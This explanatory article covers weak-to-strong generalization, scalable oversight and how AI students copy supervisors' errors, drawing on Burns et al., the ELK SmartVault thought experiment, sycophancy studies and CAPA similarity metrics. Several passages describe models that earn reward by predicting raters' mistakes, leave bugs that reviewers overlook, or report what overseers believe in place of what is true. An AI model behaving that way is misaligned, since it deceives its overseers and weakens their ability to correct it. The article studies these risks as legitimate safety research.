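# Strong AI models that copy their supervisors' errors, and what this means for scalable oversight

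## What does it mean for an AI model to copy its supervisor's errors?

Developers train AI models partly on judgements. A person or another model marks answers as right or wrong, or picks the better of two responses, and training adjusts the model until its outputs fit those choices. Whoever supplies the judgements is the *supervisor*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*. Error copying happens when the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer because it trained on that supervisor's judgements. The problem matters most when the student is more capable than the supervisor, because a student that copies the supervisor faithfully then performs worse than it could have.

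Suppose a supervisor marks proposed answers to 1,000 science questions as correct or incorrect. The marks are right for the 700 shorter items, but the supervisor gets confused by the 300 longest and marks every one of them backwards. The student is a larger model that would judge most of the long items correctly if it were trained on an accurate answer key. Instead it is trained on the supervisor's marks, and the rule that fits them best is to judge each item and then reverse the verdict if the text is long. A student that learns this rule agrees with its supervisor on every item and is right 70% of the time, but one that judges the items without reversing any verdicts will be more accurate, even though it disagrees with its supervisor on most of the long ones.

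The case is artificial, but researchers have used very similar labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues took correct labels and flipped those on the longest items. Less regular errors also arise without anyone introducing them. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), weak supervisors often have systematic biases, such as relying on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in their own training data.

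The claim that the student "knows better" has a testable meaning that doesn't depend on its inner life. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls a model capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as brief training on good examples, gets it to perform well. The student knows how to judge long items in this sense, because a modest amount of training on correct labels would get it to judge them well.

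### How judgements get into a model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of labeled examples. For each example, the model assigns a probability to every possible label. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the label in the data, whether or not that label is correct. Training changes the model's weights to lower this loss. If the supervisor has marked a correct long answer as incorrect, a student model that puts 95% on "correct" gives only 5% to the recorded label, so its loss is about 3.0. A student that reproduces the mistake with 95% confidence has a loss of about 0.05.

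Many tasks have no single right label, and for these developers usually use comparisons. People read two or more responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A *reward model* is trained to predict these choices. The developer then has an assistant model write responses, scores them with the reward model, and updates the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also mix in other signals. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company's rewards take into account. Because the reward model learns from people's choices and the assistant learns from the reward model's scores, an evaluator's mistake can pass into the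 reward model and from there into the assistant.

All of this assumes a supervisor who can tell good work from bad. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives an example where that assumption fails, in which a model writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help supervisors judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. For instance, the supervisor might get help from a second model or referee a debate between two strong ones. Bowman and colleagues require the supervision to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

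Some researchers use the term "scalable oversight" more broadly. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* also includes leaving a poor training signal as it is and hoping that the student generalizes well from it. Burns and colleagues treat that as a separate, complementary approach. Their division is more useful because it distinguishes improving the supervisor from getting a good student out of a bad supervisor, and their experiment isolates the second problem.

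### The weak-to-strong design

Testing whether a student has surpassed its supervisor requires correct answers that the supervisor lacks. If the supervisor is the best human expert, nobody has those answers. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system, on tasks where the experimenters knew the correct answers. Their procedure has four steps.

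1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on *ground truth*, the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label a new set of items that it did not train on. On its own training items it could repeat answers it had memorised, and the labels would then be better than its judgement is.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels and nothing else. This is the strong student.
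4. Fine-tune a second copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, the best estimate of what the student could do with a perfect supervisor.

The experimenters then score all three models against ground truth on test items. If the student is more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it learned from, it shows *weak-to-strong generalization*.

The original study ran this procedure on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best first move. In the third, the student was a reward model that learned to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people had preferred, but the researchers did not go on to train an assistant against it. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million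 times the pretraining compute of the smallest. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) applies the same design without language models, to linear regression, where a student fits new data points that a teacher has labelled. In the first version of that problem, student and teacher choose from the same set of functions.

Raw accuracy is hard to interpret in such an experiment, since 78.5% might be a triumph on one task and a disappointment on another. Burns and colleagues therefore report the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

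PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor from the opening case is right on 70% of the test items, the student on 78.5%, and the copy trained on ground truth (the ceiling model) on 90%. Then PGR = (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 8.5 / 20 = 0.425. Out of 1,000 items, the supervisor gets 300 wrong and the ceiling model 100, so better supervision could have removed 200 errors. The student gets 215 wrong, a net reduction of 85. A PGR of 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on ground truth would have, and a PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

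PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 72% instead of 90%, one percentage point of accuracy would change PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't show which items the student gets wrong. The 215 errors above could be mostly long items on which the student followed its supervisor, or they could include many short ones that it got wrong on its own. Distinguishing these cases requires checking item by item how often the student and supervisor agree.

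Burns and colleagues also name two differences between their experiment and human supervision of future models, both of which would make the problem look easier than it is. First, a future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, but pretraining doesn't teach a large model to predict a small model's errors. Copying may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiment than under human supervision. Second, the student model's pretraining text already contains many human-level answers to tasks like those in the experiment. Abilities that no human text displays may be harder to draw out.

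### Other routes to the same wrong answer

A student model can give the same wrong answer as its supervisor, or a different answer that is wrong because of its supervisor. This can happen in several ways, which need different fixes.

The long items are a case of *systematic error*, a mistake that follows a pattern a student model could learn to predict. Whether an error is systematic depends partly on the student, since a larger model may detect a pattern that is too subtle for a smaller one. Anthropic compares the model to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns which answers earn high grades, even when the student can see that they are flawed. In Anthropic's notation, training uses a proxy reward R, which reflects what the overseers judge to be correct, in place of an inaccessible true reward R*. If the model can predict the difference R − R*, it can collect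 reward for answers that merely look right. More labels of the same kind do not help, because they repeat the same mistake. Human supervision carries the same risk, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight.

*Random error*, by contrast, can be averaged out. Suppose the supervisor again gets 30% of the marks wrong, but this time by chance, on long and short items alike. If the student can group items that call for the same verdict, a single mark will be wrong 30% of the time, the majority of five marks about 16% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 2% of the time. A model that fits one general rule to many examples does something like this averaging automatically. When it has too few examples, or memorises individual marks, some of the noise survives as mistakes in the student. Those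 mistakes come from the supervisor's labels, but they contain no pattern for the student to carry over to new items, and more data fixes them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by UK AISI, concludes that a method that puts questions to a fallible human has to sample enough answers to overcome random error, and ask different questions to overcome systematic error.

A student and supervisor may also make the same mistake independently. Two models trained on text containing the same popular misconception can both repeat it without either learning it from the other's labels. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives shared weights, data and training processes as reasons to expect the outputs of AI systems to be more correlated than those of people. Independent shared errors could also occur in the weak-to-strong design, where Burns and colleagues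 used a supervisor and student from the same model family, with the same pretraining data. The ceiling model can serve as a control because it was not trained on the supervisor's labels. Where it also gives the supervisor's wrong answer, the student's error is not evidence of copying.

Finally, a model may defer to an opinion stated in the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by comparing a model's accuracy on a bare question with its accuracy when the user also tentatively suggests an incorrect answer. The model is the same in both runs, so removing the suggestion removes the pressure to agree with it. An error that the student copied in training, by contrast, is stored in its weights and appears even when the prompt contains no supervisor's opinion.

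Following an opinion in the prompt can overlap with learning a supervisor's errors from training. In one variant, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's verdict to every prompt as an opinion (for example, "I think this is incorrect") and then trained the student on that same verdict as the label. The student could fit its training data perfectly by repeating the opinion in the prompt, so training rewarded it for following that opinion.

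### Sycophancy toward users and toward overseers

*Sycophancy* means giving answers that match what a person believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. That person can be the model's user or someone who trains it. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the definition that has become popular comes from Sharma and colleagues and describes responses that align with the user's beliefs over the truth. The older worry was about trainers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good, and so may well hire a "Sycophant", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. The child represents the human trainers, and hiring represents training.

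A model can pick up a user's beliefs from the conversation and cater to them. The overseer, meaning whoever supplies the training signal, is normally absent from the conversation, so the model can cater to the overseer's beliefs only if it learned them during training. In the extreme case, it becomes what theorists call a human simulator, a model that answers questions by predicting what a human would believe.

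A model can cater to its overseers without catering to its user, and vice versa. If evaluators tend to trust confident medical answers, a model may give a confident, wrong reply to a neutral question from a user who has no opinion of her own. This caters to the overseers but not to any belief of the user's. A model may also give way when a user insists on a false claim, even though its evaluators reward correcting such claims. That is sycophancy toward the user, against the overseers' wishes. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds a related ambiguity in the research literature, where some authors use "sycophancy" to mean pleasing users and others treat it as a case of specification gaming, in which a model learns unintended behaviour that its training happened to reward.

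A model that copies errors copies them from its supervisor, and it need not want approval to do so. It can learn the supervisor's mistaken rule about long items without representing the supervisor at all. But a supervisor's error can also be a preference for agreement. If evaluators give higher ratings to responses that side with the user, a model that learns their ratings learns to flatter users. Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences contribute to sycophancy in this way. Sometimes the users are also the supervisors. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers.

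## Why might training favour the supervisor's belief over the truth?

The worry that a student will learn what its supervisor believes, and not what is true, rests on three premises:

1. Supervisors make systematic errors.
2. A sufficiently capable student can predict those errors.
3. Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, true or not.

If all three conditions hold, a student scores better in training by predicting the supervisor's belief than by reporting the truth. Training moves a model towards better scores, so it should move the student towards predicting that belief.

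A short calculation shows the size of the advantage. Take again the supervisor who marks the longest items backwards, this time 200 out of 1,000. A student that always gives the true answer matches 80% of the labels, and one that predicts the supervisor matches them all. The loss shows the same gap. If the truthful student puts probability *q* on the true answer for every item, its average loss (the cross-entropy) is

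−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.8, where it is about 0.50 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). More confidence raises it, to about 0.93 at *q* = 0.99. The student that predicts the supervisor can put almost all its probability on the recorded label each time, which brings its loss close to 0.

If the same 200 errors are instead scattered at random, no student can tell from an item whether its label is wrong, so none can expect to match more than 80% of the labels on new items. The best prediction of the supervisor now gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, as the truthful student already does. Both students have a loss of 0.50, so predicting the supervisor no longer has an advantage.

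The gap also adds up over a dataset. With 10,000 labels and 20% predictable errors, predicting the supervisor lowers the total loss by about 5,000 nats. With only one predictable error, it lowers the total by about 10. Training procedures have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some rules over others that fit the data equally well. A bias towards truthful answers might outweigh 10 nats, but it would have to be very strong to outweigh 5,000.

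### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, works through this problem using the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system relies on a *predictor*, a model that forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences, people judge the forecast videos, and the vault carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

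But a video can look good when the diamond is gone, because the actions might have swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering, so the model contains the information the evaluators lack. The obvious way to get it out is to add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the answers for simple scenarios they can fully follow, and the developer hopes that the reporter will also answer honestly in scenarios nobody can follow.

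This training could produce two very different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on some of the others. The *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. For example, the predictor's variables might record what occupies every point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and picks the option that contains them. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

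| What happens | Evaluator's label for "Is the diamond in the room?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video perfectly | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If a perfectly faked video gets into the training data, the human will label it incorrectly. The simulator, which predicts the human's answer, will match that label, and training will penalise the translator, which reports what the model knows, for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect training to favour the simulator if the human ever makes a mistake.

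Even with every such case removed from the data, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training and have the same loss, so inductive bias determines which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether it would favour the simulator, and that this uncertainty was reason enough to worry. Their research method is deliberately pessimistic. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" looks for any coherent case in which it would produce a bad reporter. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy.

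Most of their report consists of rounds of this game. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. An operator who exploited one of a hundred software flaws knows that the camera footage is false, while an observer might check three other flaws and find nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets labels wrong, and the translator does better. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter also matches the operator's labels, but it fails later, when an attack depends on physics that no human understands.

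In another round the builder penalises complexity, but this favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator needs something like a dictionary between two sets of concepts, which grows with the predictor's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for a penalty on computing time, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This penalty works only if the training questions are hard enough to make simulating a human slow, and they couldn't show that the questions would be.

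The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, considers penalising reporters whose answers vary too little with the predictor's internal state, because the translator's answers should depend on that state more closely than the simulator's. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a human would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the state but still reflect only what the human could infer.

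The counterexamples show that a low training loss, even on flawless labels, is no evidence about which reporter the developer has trained. They don't prove that the problem is insoluble, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### How predictable are human errors?

Christiano and colleagues think mistakes in the labels are the easier part of the problem. If a training procedure favoured the translator on perfect data, it would still do so with some small number of mistakes, just as a bias towards truth could outweigh 10 nats in the calculation above. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They also suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, so that doubtful cases do no damage.

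Developers can avoid some systematic errors in supervision by leaving out the items their supervisors find hard. This helps less with mistakes the supervisors don't suspect. For example, a person fooled by a perfectly faked video would confidently mark the honest answer wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts more weight on the mistakes themselves. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a reader quotes the passage and says they don't understand why the point should be so serious. Yudkowsky's reason is that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards raters assign would kill the raters. He doesn't claim that any of the difficulties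 on his list is impossible to solve in principle, only that humanity is not on course to solve them on the first critical try.

The phrase "compactly describable" matters to the argument about copying because a student needs few examples to learn a rule as short as the one about long items.

Critics of Yudkowsky's point have answered it with experiments on image classifiers. The classifiers still generalised well after the experimenters replaced many of the training labels with wrong ones, even when the wrong labels were biased towards the classes most easily confused with the right one. That bias looks like a systematic error that the model did not copy.

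Defenders of the point replied that the correct label had remained the most common one for each class. When the experimenters made a wrong label as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from almost 90% to around 50%. To see why this matters, suppose that 20% of the 1s in a dataset of handwritten digits are labelled "7". A classifier that predicts the labels perfectly will give a new 1 an 80% chance of being labelled "1" and a 20% chance of being labelled "7". If the researchers score only its most probable answer, it gets the item right, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has learned the labellers' error rate exactly.

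The critics pointed out that accuracy had slipped well before the wrong label became as common as the right one, whereas on the defenders' account it should have stayed flat until then. (Noise may simply leave the classifier with less usable data, which would explain the decline without supporting either side.) They also argued that mislabelling a fixed share of one class is itself an error with a short description. If such errors were as harmful as Yudkowsky says, more of them should have done noticeably more harm long before they became the majority.

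The defenders have the stronger argument here, but it adds little support to their overall position. If a wrong label is less common than the right one for every kind of item the student can recognise, it behaves much like the random errors in the opening calculation, where predicting the supervisor and reporting the truth lead to the same top answer. The argument for error copying is about recognisable items on which the supervisor is *usually* wrong. The noise experiments stopped at the point where a wrong label became as common as the right one, so they are poor evidence for either side.

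### Does copying a weaker mind take too much capacity?

Another objection is that a student may be unable to reproduce its supervisor's errors, even if those errors have patterns. A model can be more capable than its supervisor without being able to imitate it, so even with many labels it may not learn to behave like the supervisor. To reproduce an old games console faithfully, a modern computer needs far more processing power than the console had. It would need much less to run an equally good game written for the computer itself. Similarly, a student may need far more capacity to reproduce a supervisor's particular mistakes than to match its accuracy.

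Suppose the supervisor has two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails, and gives each a probability of one half. If it draws a fresh label from this mixture for each toss, the labels look like the record of a fair coin. A student might have both of these hypotheses and many more, yet be unable to imitate the labels because it lacks the hypothesis "fair coin". When a student can't fit a mistake, it has to treat it as noise, much as a reader who considers only grammatical sentences reads past the typing errors in a textbook.

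The standard reply to the capacity argument is that the protection it describes is temporary. The supervisor's complexity is fixed, at least while humans supervise, but the student's capacity will grow. Given enough labels, a large enough student should eventually be able to fit the supervisor's mistakes too. On this view, the protection is strongest when student and supervisor are close in ability. In the best-known experiments, by Burns and colleagues, larger students instead copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but those experiments cover a limited range of models and tasks.

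The capacity argument has a weakness even if models grow no larger. A student can copy an error without emulating the whole supervisor, because it needs only a rule that predicts the error. For the long items, that rule fits in one line. Limited capacity therefore gives real protection against idiosyncratic mistakes, which arise from the details of how a particular mind works, but almost none against the compact ones that Yudkowsky describes.

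Human supervisors may also be easier to imitate than the games console example suggests. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor of a world with people in it already needs a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained alongside it would almost inevitably reuse that model. Burns and colleagues warned of a similar problem in language models pretrained on human writing.

Training doesn't necessarily produce the student that would have the lowest loss. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, makes many small changes to a pretrained model rather than comparing all possible models, so it tends to bring out what the model can learn easily. If the student already represents the correct answers, a few labels may be enough to connect that representation to the output, while the supervisor's exceptions take longer to learn. Stopping training early could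 then leave the student more truthful than the loss comparison would suggest. But if pretraining has made "what people would say" just as easy to learn, training could favour a student that simulates the supervisor for the same reason. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which student training produces, because the loss calculation alone can't predict it.

### Training on answers that can be checked

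When the reward comes from an automated check instead of someone's opinion, training no longer rewards agreement with the supervisor. A developer can run a model's program against a set of tests, or pass its mathematical proof to a proof checker, which verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. If a human reviewer reliably overlooks a certain kind of bug, a model that has learned to predict the reviewer can leave the bug in without losing the reviewer's approval. A test that triggers the bug will still fail the program, whatever the reviewer thinks.

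The recorded labels in the opening calculation are now the true answers. The truthful student matches 100% of them with a loss near 0, and the student that predicts the human matches 80% with a loss of 0.50 at best. Christiano and colleagues observe that, in the vault example, training would likewise favour the direct translator over a simulator of the observers if there were an independent way to find out what had happened in cases that fool those observers.

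This exception holds only where the check is accurate. Tests cover the cases that someone thought to include, so a program can pass them all and fail elsewhere. If the person who wrote the tests misunderstood the task, a correct program can fail them. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In each case, human error can still enter the training signal through the design of the check, even if no person grades individual answers. Training then rewards the model for predicting what the check will accept, even where that differs from the truth.

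Much valuable work has no such check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI agents doing alignment research would have to reliably perform "fuzzy" tasks, meaning tasks that are hard to supervise. Some of their output could be arguments that humans can't evaluate. A supervisor can check whether an experiment's code runs, but has to judge whether the experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it, and that judgement brings the supervisor's beliefs back into the training signal.

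Jan Leike is more hopeful about such work in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argues that checking work is easier than producing it, and that this holds for academic research, including alignment research. He may well be right, and if so, a supervisor could oversee a student somewhat more capable than itself. But checking can be easier than producing and still be unreliable. A reviewer who could never have written a paper might judge nine in ten of its claims correctly. If the reviewer's mistakes are always about the same sort of claim, a student can still gain by learning which sort it is.

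AI assistance might make the reviewers better. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating work from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the AI system and how its developers made it. He considers it an open question how far AI help can extend people's ability to evaluate the work itself. If people can't evaluate the work even with that help, their confidence in it has to rest on the process, and so partly on knowing whether training produced something like a translator or a simulator.

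Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described this worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether anything was wrong, he wrote, developers have ground truth and can fix the faults they find. They lose this with a system smarter than its overseers, because its actions may be too complex to understand and its faults too subtle to catch. He didn't think developers had really met this problem yet. AI assistance was useful for reading some long records, but in his view that was because the models did a great deal, not because any of it was beyond human understanding.

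Hubinger's assessment concerns what a reviewer could find out by looking closely. A model can start copying errors on tasks well within that reviewer's ability, because copying depends on the labels used in training. Raters who work quickly or share a mistaken belief can mislabel tasks in predictable ways, even when a more careful person would have judged them correctly.

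## How can error copying be measured?

Researchers can check for error copying by comparing a student's answers with its supervisor's and with the correct ones. The most common comparisons use overall accuracy, but a student that copies heavily can have the same accuracy as one that doesn't copy at all.

With some invented details added, the 1,000-item example illustrates this. The supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no items and gets 700 right. The student gives the same answer on 665 of those 700. It also repeats 180 of the supervisor's 300 wrong answers and gets the other 120 items right, so it is right on 665 + 120 = 785 items. The *ceiling student*, the copy of the same model trained on ground truth, gets 900 right. The table adds a second student that also gets 785 right but makes its errors on a different set of items.

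| | Student | Second student | Ceiling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 700 items the supervisor gets right | 35 | 150 | 35 |
| Errors on the 300 items the supervisor gets wrong | 180 | 65 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% | 90% |
| PGR | 0.425 | 0.425 | 1 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 84.5% | 61.5% | 73% |
| Error agreement | 60% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Error agreement in excess of the ceiling student's | 38.3 points | 0 | 0 |

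### From accuracy to shared errors

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the same for both students, because they are equally accurate. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that perfectly imitated its supervisor, flaws included, would have a PGR of 0. But a student that corrected 100 of its supervisor's errors and made 100 new ones would also have a PGR of 0. EleutherAI calculates PGR from AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. A student that scores every item too high can lose accuracy without losing any AUC, so PGR values from different studies aren't always comparable.

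*Agreement* is the share of test items on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. Two accurate models will agree on most items because both are right, so high agreement between them is not evidence of copying. In the example, the ceiling student agrees with the supervisor 73% of the time, although it never saw the supervisor's labels.

Agreement is more informative when it exceeds the supervisor's accuracy. The supervisor gets 700 items right, so if the student agrees with it on 845, they must share at least 145 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found agreement above supervisor accuracy in their experiments and took it as a sign that students were imitating some errors, though it shows only that they shared them. A student can also share many errors when agreement doesn't exceed the supervisor's accuracy, for example by agreeing on 550 of the items the supervisor gets right and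 150 of those it gets wrong.

*Error agreement* counts the shared mistakes directly. It is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers on which the student gives the same wrong answer, here 180 out of 300, or 60%. For yes-or-no items it can be worked out from published totals. An item that the supervisor gets right adds to both agreement and student accuracy if the student also gets it right, and to neither if the student gets it wrong. Any difference between the two totals therefore comes from the supervisor's errors:

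error agreement = 1/2 + (agreement − student accuracy) / (2 × supervisor error rate)

In the example this is 0.5 + 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.6. If agreement is lower than the student's accuracy, error agreement is under 50%, which means that on the items the supervisor gets wrong, the student gives the correct answer more often than the supervisor's answer.

Burns and colleagues reported error agreement for students of different sizes. It is the most direct of their measures, but the 60% in the example is hard to interpret. When an item has only two possible answers and the supervisor gets it wrong, a student that also gets it wrong must give the same answer, even if it isn't copying. A student that tossed a coin would have an error agreement of 50%. The problem is smaller in tasks with many possible answers, such as chess puzzles, where two players who both miss the best move will often choose different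 bad ones. Even there, the items the supervisor gets wrong are probably harder than average, and a student will get some of them wrong without copying.

The ceiling student, which did not train on the supervisor's labels, gives an estimate of how many errors the student would have shared without copying. It shares 65 of the supervisor's 300 errors, or 21.7%. Subtracting this from the student's 60% leaves an *excess error agreement* of 38.3 points, or 115 items, which is better evidence of copying than the full 60%. Counting every shared error as copied would attribute 180 of the student's 215 mistakes to copying, but the comparison with the ceiling student supports a figure nearer 115.

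In this example, those 115 items also account for the whole difference in accuracy between the student and the ceiling student, since both make 35 errors on the items the supervisor gets right. The second student is just as far below the ceiling, but all of its extra errors are on items the supervisor got right. The supervisor's labels may have harmed the second student's training, but it didn't copy the supervisor's mistakes.

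Burns and colleagues trained the ceiling students needed for this subtraction, but they defined their measure, error agreement, without subtracting. The difference that the subtraction gives seems to have no established name. It overstates copying if bad labels make a student worse in general, because a weaker student will fail more of the hard items, including those the supervisor fails. Separating that effect from copying requires another kind of control, one that changes the supervisor's errors.

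### CAPA and the similarity of models

Another way to allow for coincidence is to calculate how often two models would agree if their errors were unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of this kind called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

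The observed agreement between two models on a multiple-choice question is the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match. To calculate it, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. CAPA uses the average over all questions.

Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, then

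chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right. The second covers cases where both are wrong and choose the same wrong option by chance, assuming that independent models spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options. With four options and two models that each assign a probability of 0.6 to the right answer, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. If these models actually agree 60% of the time, CAPA is about 0.32. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

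CAPA builds on *error consistency*, an older measure for comparing the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Error consistency counts only whether two models are both right or both wrong, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. CAPA treats different wrong answers as disagreement. It also takes account of confidence, so the score can change even if no answer does. Even two identical models get a CAPA of 0 if they put 50% on each option of every yes-or-no question, because their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.5.

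CAPA equals error consistency when the items are yes-or-no and only each model's chosen answer is used. In the 1,000-item example, the supervisor and the student have a chance agreement of 0.7 × 0.785 + 0.3 × 0.215 = 0.614 and an observed agreement of 0.845, so their CAPA is about 0.60. For the supervisor and the ceiling student, it is about 0.21, even though the ceiling student copied nothing. The chance correction removes the agreement expected from the models' accuracy, but two models can still share errors for reasons other than copying, because they were pretrained on the same text or because some items are hard for all models.

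Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar each student was to its supervisor before the student trained on the supervisor's labels, so their results don't measure copying. They wanted to see whether this similarity would predict how much the student gained. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. Students gained more on tasks where they had started out less similar to their supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

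Their explanation is that the supervisor and the student have different knowledge, and that the student can acquire some of the supervisor's. This is plausible in their experiment because the small supervisors had already been trained on the task and were more accurate on average (79.2%) than the untrained large students (75.1%). The students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels, and the ceiling students reached 86.3%.

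Another part of the study comes closer to measuring copying. Goel and colleagues sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling student had answered them correctly. On items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling student got right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time on average. If the tasks kept the yes-or-no form that Burns and colleagues had given them, the student repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28.1%. The corresponding figure in the 1,000-item example is at least 115 out of 235, or 49%. Goel and colleagues trained their students with a method from the earlier study that increases a student's confidence in its own predictions, so ordinary training might have produced more copying. But some of the 28.1% may have nothing to do with the supervisor, since two training runs of the same model rarely produce identical answers.

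The same doubt applies to the items that the ceiling student got wrong and the supervisor got right. The trained student was right on 42.2% of these, which Goel and colleagues say can only be due to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That claim is too strong, because the student must be close to undecided on some of these items, and a different training run could change its answers. Training a second ceiling student on ground truth, with the examples in a different order, would show how many answers change because of the order alone.

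Still, the result matters for PGR because it suggests that a student could exceed the strong ceiling. A student that was right wherever either the supervisor or the ceiling student was right would have reached 89.2%. Based on average accuracies, the students recovered about 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling but only 33% of the gap to this higher one. A student that ignored its supervisor would avoid copying errors, but it would also learn nothing from the supervisor.

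CAPA also predicted how AI judges grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. For instance, the judge Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). A judge that shares a model's misconception will presumably mark the resulting wrong answers as correct, and training on the judge's marks would then reward those answers.

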